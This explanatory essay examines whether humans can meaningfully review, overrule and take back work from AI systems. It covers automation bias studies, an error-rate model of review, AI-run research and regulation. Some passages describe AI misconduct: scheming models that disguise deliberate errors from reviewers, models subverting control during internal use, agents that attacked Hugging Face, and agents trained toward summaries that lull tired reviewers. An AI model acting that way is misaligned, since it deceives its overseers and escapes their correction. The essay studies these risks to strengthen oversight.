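Those reasons may not be the ones that produced the recommendation. In the Navier–Stokes case, researchers had both a formal proof and a written one, so they could discover that the two didn't match. A ministry would normally have only the AI's explanation. Officials could test that explanation by comparing what it predicts, such as the number of cases in each district after a month, with what happens.

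Brune and van Erven think that people must remain responsible for understanding a mathematical result and standing behind it, including where it informs policy. A ministry could apply this by requiring a named official to explain an AI's plan, and answer questions about it without help, before the plan takes effect. That would limit the ministry to plans that somebody there can understand, so it would sometimes have to turn down a better one.

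## Can humans still review and reverse decisions made by AI?

An official who can explain an AI's vaccine plan may still be unable to stop it. She needs formal authority under the ministry's rules to reject the plan. To overrule the AI in practice, she also needs time, information the AI didn't select for her, enough knowledge to see what is wrong, and a minister who won't punish her for the delay. People will still need their vaccines after she rejects the plan, so the ministry also has to be able to resume the work without the AI.

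Formal authority is the easiest to keep, because it requires only a line in the regulations. The practical abilities to overrule AI and to take back its work require staff time every year, and a ministry that stops funding them may not notice the loss until it needs them. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes an imagined July 2028 in which superintelligent systems have instructions to obey a human Oversight Committee. The committee is still formally in charge, but the systems make nearly all the most important decisions.

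People can lose practical control while still feeling in control. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions, though AI wrote their job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and summarised what candidates had said. One recruiter saw no need to double-check whom her AI filter had screened out. Another moved candidates forward "almost blindly" once a bot had approved them, and still felt in control because she was responsible. The interviews can't show how often AI changed who got a job. Recruiters can't find this out either if they never look at the rejected applicants.

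### Bainbridge's irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories and power stations. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when one appears. Operators who rarely control a plant by hand get worse at it, but they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. The better the automation works, the less practice they get. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

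Experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Asking operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who took over suddenly also lacked a feel for what the plant had been doing. In plants run by hand, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

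Even well-trained operators can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because companies install computers to decide faster than people and take more into account. Operators can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it wasn't good enough to run the plant. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If people must check the details, the computer has to work at a speed and by methods they can follow, even when that is less efficient. For failures too fast for anyone to handle, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that if none was possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

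*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the irony to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". While a plant operator watches a fixed set of dials, someone supervising an agent has to follow a stream of plans, actions and explanations, and the explanations may not match what the agent did. The agent also keeps asking for permission, and after enough requests people stop reading what they approve, which is called approval fatigue.

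Tired reviewers could also make the agents worse. Developers often train AI on what users approve, and a tired person is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training would reward agents for writing such summaries, which make the next reviewer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't report a system where it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that people can evaluate a page of search results at leisure, but have to authorise an agent's actions as it works. This is a good answer about the demands on reviewers' attention. Their claim that using AI weakens reviewers' skills has less support, because studies of experienced doctors have had conflicting results and covered only months. Even a reviewer whose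 skills were intact would miss things if she had to approve 300 actions a day. If attention is the main problem, grouping small actions into one meaningful decision would help her more than retraining.

### What happens when people check a machine

Psychologists have studied *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, since the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simplified flying task. Some students had a computer aid that usually warned them of events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to warn them of an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, while students without the aid responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time.

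Professionals show the same tendency. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists saw suggestions throughout, so the study can't show how they would have done without them. The results suggest that experience protects people, though far from completely.

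People may defer to AI partly because they defer to advice in general. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them warier of algorithms. Even so, if a ministry replaced its AI with outside consultants, its officials might defer to them just as much.

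Better design can help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested similar designs on 199 people, such as making them decide first or wait for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses its software by user satisfaction will probably avoid them.

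For about five years from 2014, Polish job centres had clerks review a computer's recommendations. The computer sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get, using a fixed scoring system much simpler than modern AI. The clerk formally made the decision and could change the category. According to Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), clerks changed it in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their superiors.

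A short questionnaire seems unlikely to have identified the right help for more than 99% of people, so accuracy probably doesn't explain why the clerks agreed with the scores so often. The clerks could correct individual cases, but the system ended only after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018 because the government had not set out the rules properly in law. The government abolished it the next year.

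### When review reduces errors

Even an attentive reviewer can add more errors than she corrects. Suppose a ministry's AI accepts or rejects 10,000 vaccine injury claims and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100 errors. A reviewer who checks every claim corrects 60% of the errors, leaving 40. But she also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 198. The ministry ends up with 238 errors, more than twice as many as it had without her.

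Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. In every N decisions she removes c × e × N errors and adds w × (1 − e) × N. Her review therefore reduces errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e).

In the example, the left side is 0.6% and the right side is 1.98%. Even if she caught all 100 of the AI's errors, she would add 198 of her own with w at 2%. At her current catch rate, she would reduce the total number of errors only if she wrongly overturned fewer than about 0.6% of correct decisions.

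The condition also means that a reviewer can become harmful without getting any worse, simply because the AI improves. Here is the same reviewer with different AI systems:

| AI error rate | Errors without review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 580 |
| 5% | 500 | 390 |
| 3% | 300 | 314 |
| 1% | 100 | 238 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 204 |

Her review stops helping when the AI's error rate falls below w/(c + w), or about 3.2%. Experiments fit this pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 of them in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

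A ministry can often fix this by changing what the reviewer is allowed to do. In the example, she objects to 258 decisions, and 60 of her objections are correct. Suppose each objection sends the decision to a colleague instead of overturning it, and the colleague upholds 90% of her correct objections and 10% of her mistaken ones. The ministry then removes 54 errors and adds about 20, so the total number of errors falls from 100 to about 66. Courts of appeal work on a similar principle. The gain depends on the colleague not tending to make the same mistakes as the reviewer.

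This calculation counts all errors as equally bad. If the AI's typical mistake is to release a contaminated batch of vaccine, and the reviewer's is to hold back a good one, the 60 mistakes she catches may matter far more than the 198 she makes. Her review does more good than harm if the AI's kind of error is more than 3.3 times as harmful as hers.

Errors also tend to come in groups. One fault could make the AI reject every claimant with a particular illness. A reviewer who notices the pattern after five cases, and gets someone to repair the system, saves hundreds of later claimants whom the sum leaves out. But a reviewer who learned from the same medical guidelines as the AI may miss the errors it makes. She might then catch 60% of the errors that a ministry planted to test her, but far fewer of the real ones.

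Legitimacy is a separate reason for human review. Someone whose claim is rejected may be entitled to a decision from a person who can give reasons and answer for them, even if this means slightly more errors. A ministry could provide this by letting rejected claimants ask for a human decision. Officials could then review a few hundred contested cases properly instead of signing 10,000 decisions unread, which would give claimants someone to blame without giving their cases any further consideration.

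The calculation also assumes that the AI isn't trying to hide its errors from the reviewer. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, describes the work of his organisation, Apollo Research, on scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals. If 10 of the AI's 100 errors are deliberate and well disguised, the reviewer could catch 60 of the 90 honest mistakes and none of the deliberate ones, and her measured catch rate would still be 60%.

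### Who reviews the AI researchers?

The hardest reviewing job may belong to people at the AI companies, which are handing more and more of AI development to AI. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that the public hasn't grasped what this means. In her account, people would end up reading the results of experiments that AI ran and reports that AI wrote, while trying to check that the systems were still on task. She imagines a research chief whose next report arrives before she has finished the last one. People wouldn't have enough attention to follow all the agents, so they would need AI to tell them what the agents were doing.

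People may not have enough time to review everything AI agents produce. Suppose agents write 2,000 reports a day, and 100 researchers can each read 20 of them carefully. If output then doubles three times, to 16,000 reports a day, the researchers can read only an eighth of them. Reading a random eighth would give them a good estimate of how often agents make ordinary mistakes, but only a 12.5% chance of seeing any particular dangerous report. If they let an AI choose which reports they read, their review depends on its choices.

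Piper is less convincing on timing. She writes that the companies plan this for next spring, about a year earlier than OpenAI's own target for an automated researcher. She also assumes that more automation means less oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider that an open question. They define the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap because agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor agents constantly, which human staff wouldn't accept. It could widen the gap if companies employ fewer researchers, or if those who remain no longer follow the details. The gap could also widen when a company does more checking, because faster research needs more of it.

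Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which is happening. Apollo Research has called for reports to the government on how much of the work AI does, according to Mowshowitz. These would help only partly, because a percentage wouldn't show whether companies had also handed over the important decisions. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes that kind of handover as a priority for the organisation.

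Chan and colleagues propose more direct measures. Companies could record how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems try to subvert their instructions. They could also recheck past work and count the errors that reviewers missed. This last measure takes the most effort, but it is the only one that estimates what share of errors reviewers catch, which is needed to tell whether review works. Governments could collect some of these figures confidentially and publish industry totals, which would partly address companies' concerns about trade secrets.

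OpenAI has published its own figures and says it wants to encourage others to do the same. That is useful, but a company that reports voluntarily can choose which figures to publish. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, also quotes two outside researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that companies have often not deployed their internal safeguards. Chan and Manning wrote a paper with senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

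Another approach is to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies. In September 2026 leading AI companies committed to giving them access like that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Two months later Apollo announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they would look for, including whether models subvert control during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the project, so Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. OpenAI had at least agreed that Apollo could publicly describe the limits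 of its work. Without that right, an evaluator might have to publish a reassuring result without disclosing what it couldn't examine.

### The cost of waiting for people

Companies have a strong reason to cut human review even if they value it. Suppose two companies run the same research cycle, and each cycle makes their AI 3% better. The AI's part takes one day. The first company then waits four days for people to review the work, and the second doesn't wait. After 100 days, the first company has completed 20 cycles and its AI is 1.8 times as good as at the start, while the second has completed 100 cycles and its AI is about 19 times as good.

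Skipping review has drawbacks too, since some faults will get through. But if faults wiped out half of the second company's cycles, its AI would still be 4.4 times as good as at the start. It would have to lose 80 of its 100 cycles before the careful company caught up. This calculation includes only faults that slow down the company itself. If its AI damages someone else's hospital, the company keeps its lead unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

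In 2026, people at a leading AI company could still halt their systems in practice. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models while it strengthened its monitoring, and later resumed some of the work under tighter controls. OpenAI has said that it lost ground to competitors by suspending work in September.

Fear of falling behind can lead organisations to adopt AI even without a proven advantage. One of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed believed that companies which didn't use AI would not survive, and others had been told by their superiors to use it more. Job seekers were also using AI, which flooded recruiters with applications and pushed them towards automatic filters. Yet the recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency. If that is typical, some organisations are giving up human judgement for very little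 benefit.

Regulation can keep humans involved even when competition favours removing them. Regulators require at least two pilots on large passenger jets, although an airline with one pilot per flight could sell cheaper tickets. All airlines bear the cost, so none is at a disadvantage. A rule that every AI company must wait for human review could work the same way within one country, but foreign companies might ignore it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, examined their argument and found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up AI development or what dangers would follow. It still considered some preparation justified.

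An inspector can also count the pilots in a cockpit much more easily than she can tell whether a reviewer was paying attention. Any rule about human review has to account for how hard attention is to check.

### Legal duties and minimum numbers

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It applies to AI systems for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are meant to give people the practical ability to overrule AI as well as the formal right.

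Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 22-fold in the 16 months from August 2026 to December 2027. By the time officials have to oversee AI under the Act, it may therefore be able to do much longer tasks than the systems the Act's drafters knew.

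The duty also does little about the companies that Piper describes, because AI research isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Mitchell and colleagues add that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do what the rules ask. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan (not the Oxford mathematician) examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

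That approach seems better because an agency could use the condition above to test the oversight. It could plant errors and count how many its reviewers caught, but it would also have to count the correct decisions they overturned. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors during everyday work too, and giving reviewers a break or more training when they miss them. They warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results.

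Moon and Boudreaux, at RAND, recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in the groups that can settle a decision, at least in democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. The right minimum would depend on how much legitimacy a decision needs and how easily people could reverse it. A minimum would stop a ministry from quietly reducing a committee of five people to one, but all five could still approve whatever the AI proposes, so it would also need rules on how much time they have to review a proposal and what information they can see.

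### Testing whether people could take the work back

RAND advises checking whether human decision-making could be restored. Laws mostly neglect whether people would be able to resume the work. Moon and Boudreaux say that this requires an organisation to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means for people to deliberate together. Without these, a minister may have the right to switch off a faulty AI but be unable to do so safely.

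A ministry could run a drill to test whether its staff can manage without AI. Once a year, one of its ten regions would run its vaccination programme for a week without AI. Inspectors would record how long staff took to make their first decisions, how many appointments they missed, and how their errors compared with the AI's. If the region normally handles 5,000 appointments a day and staff manage 1,000, the ministry would know it had to ration vaccines during a long AI failure, and could decide in advance who gets vaccinated first. It could also work out how many more people to train.

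The drill would delay some people's vaccines, so the ministry would probably want to start with low-risk cases, though it would learn less from them. A week everyone has prepared for is also easier to handle than a sudden failure, and staff might quietly rely on plans the AI had made the week before. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

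Such drills would be hardest to keep up when the AI was working well. A reader commenting on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that if AI systems perform well, nothing exposes the loss of human ability, and the money spent on preserving it looks more and more like waste. A ministry that had gone ten years without a serious failure could easily cut the drill from its budget. Parliament could make that harder by requiring the drill by law and having the national auditor publish the results, as long as auditors could still judge them without asking the AI.
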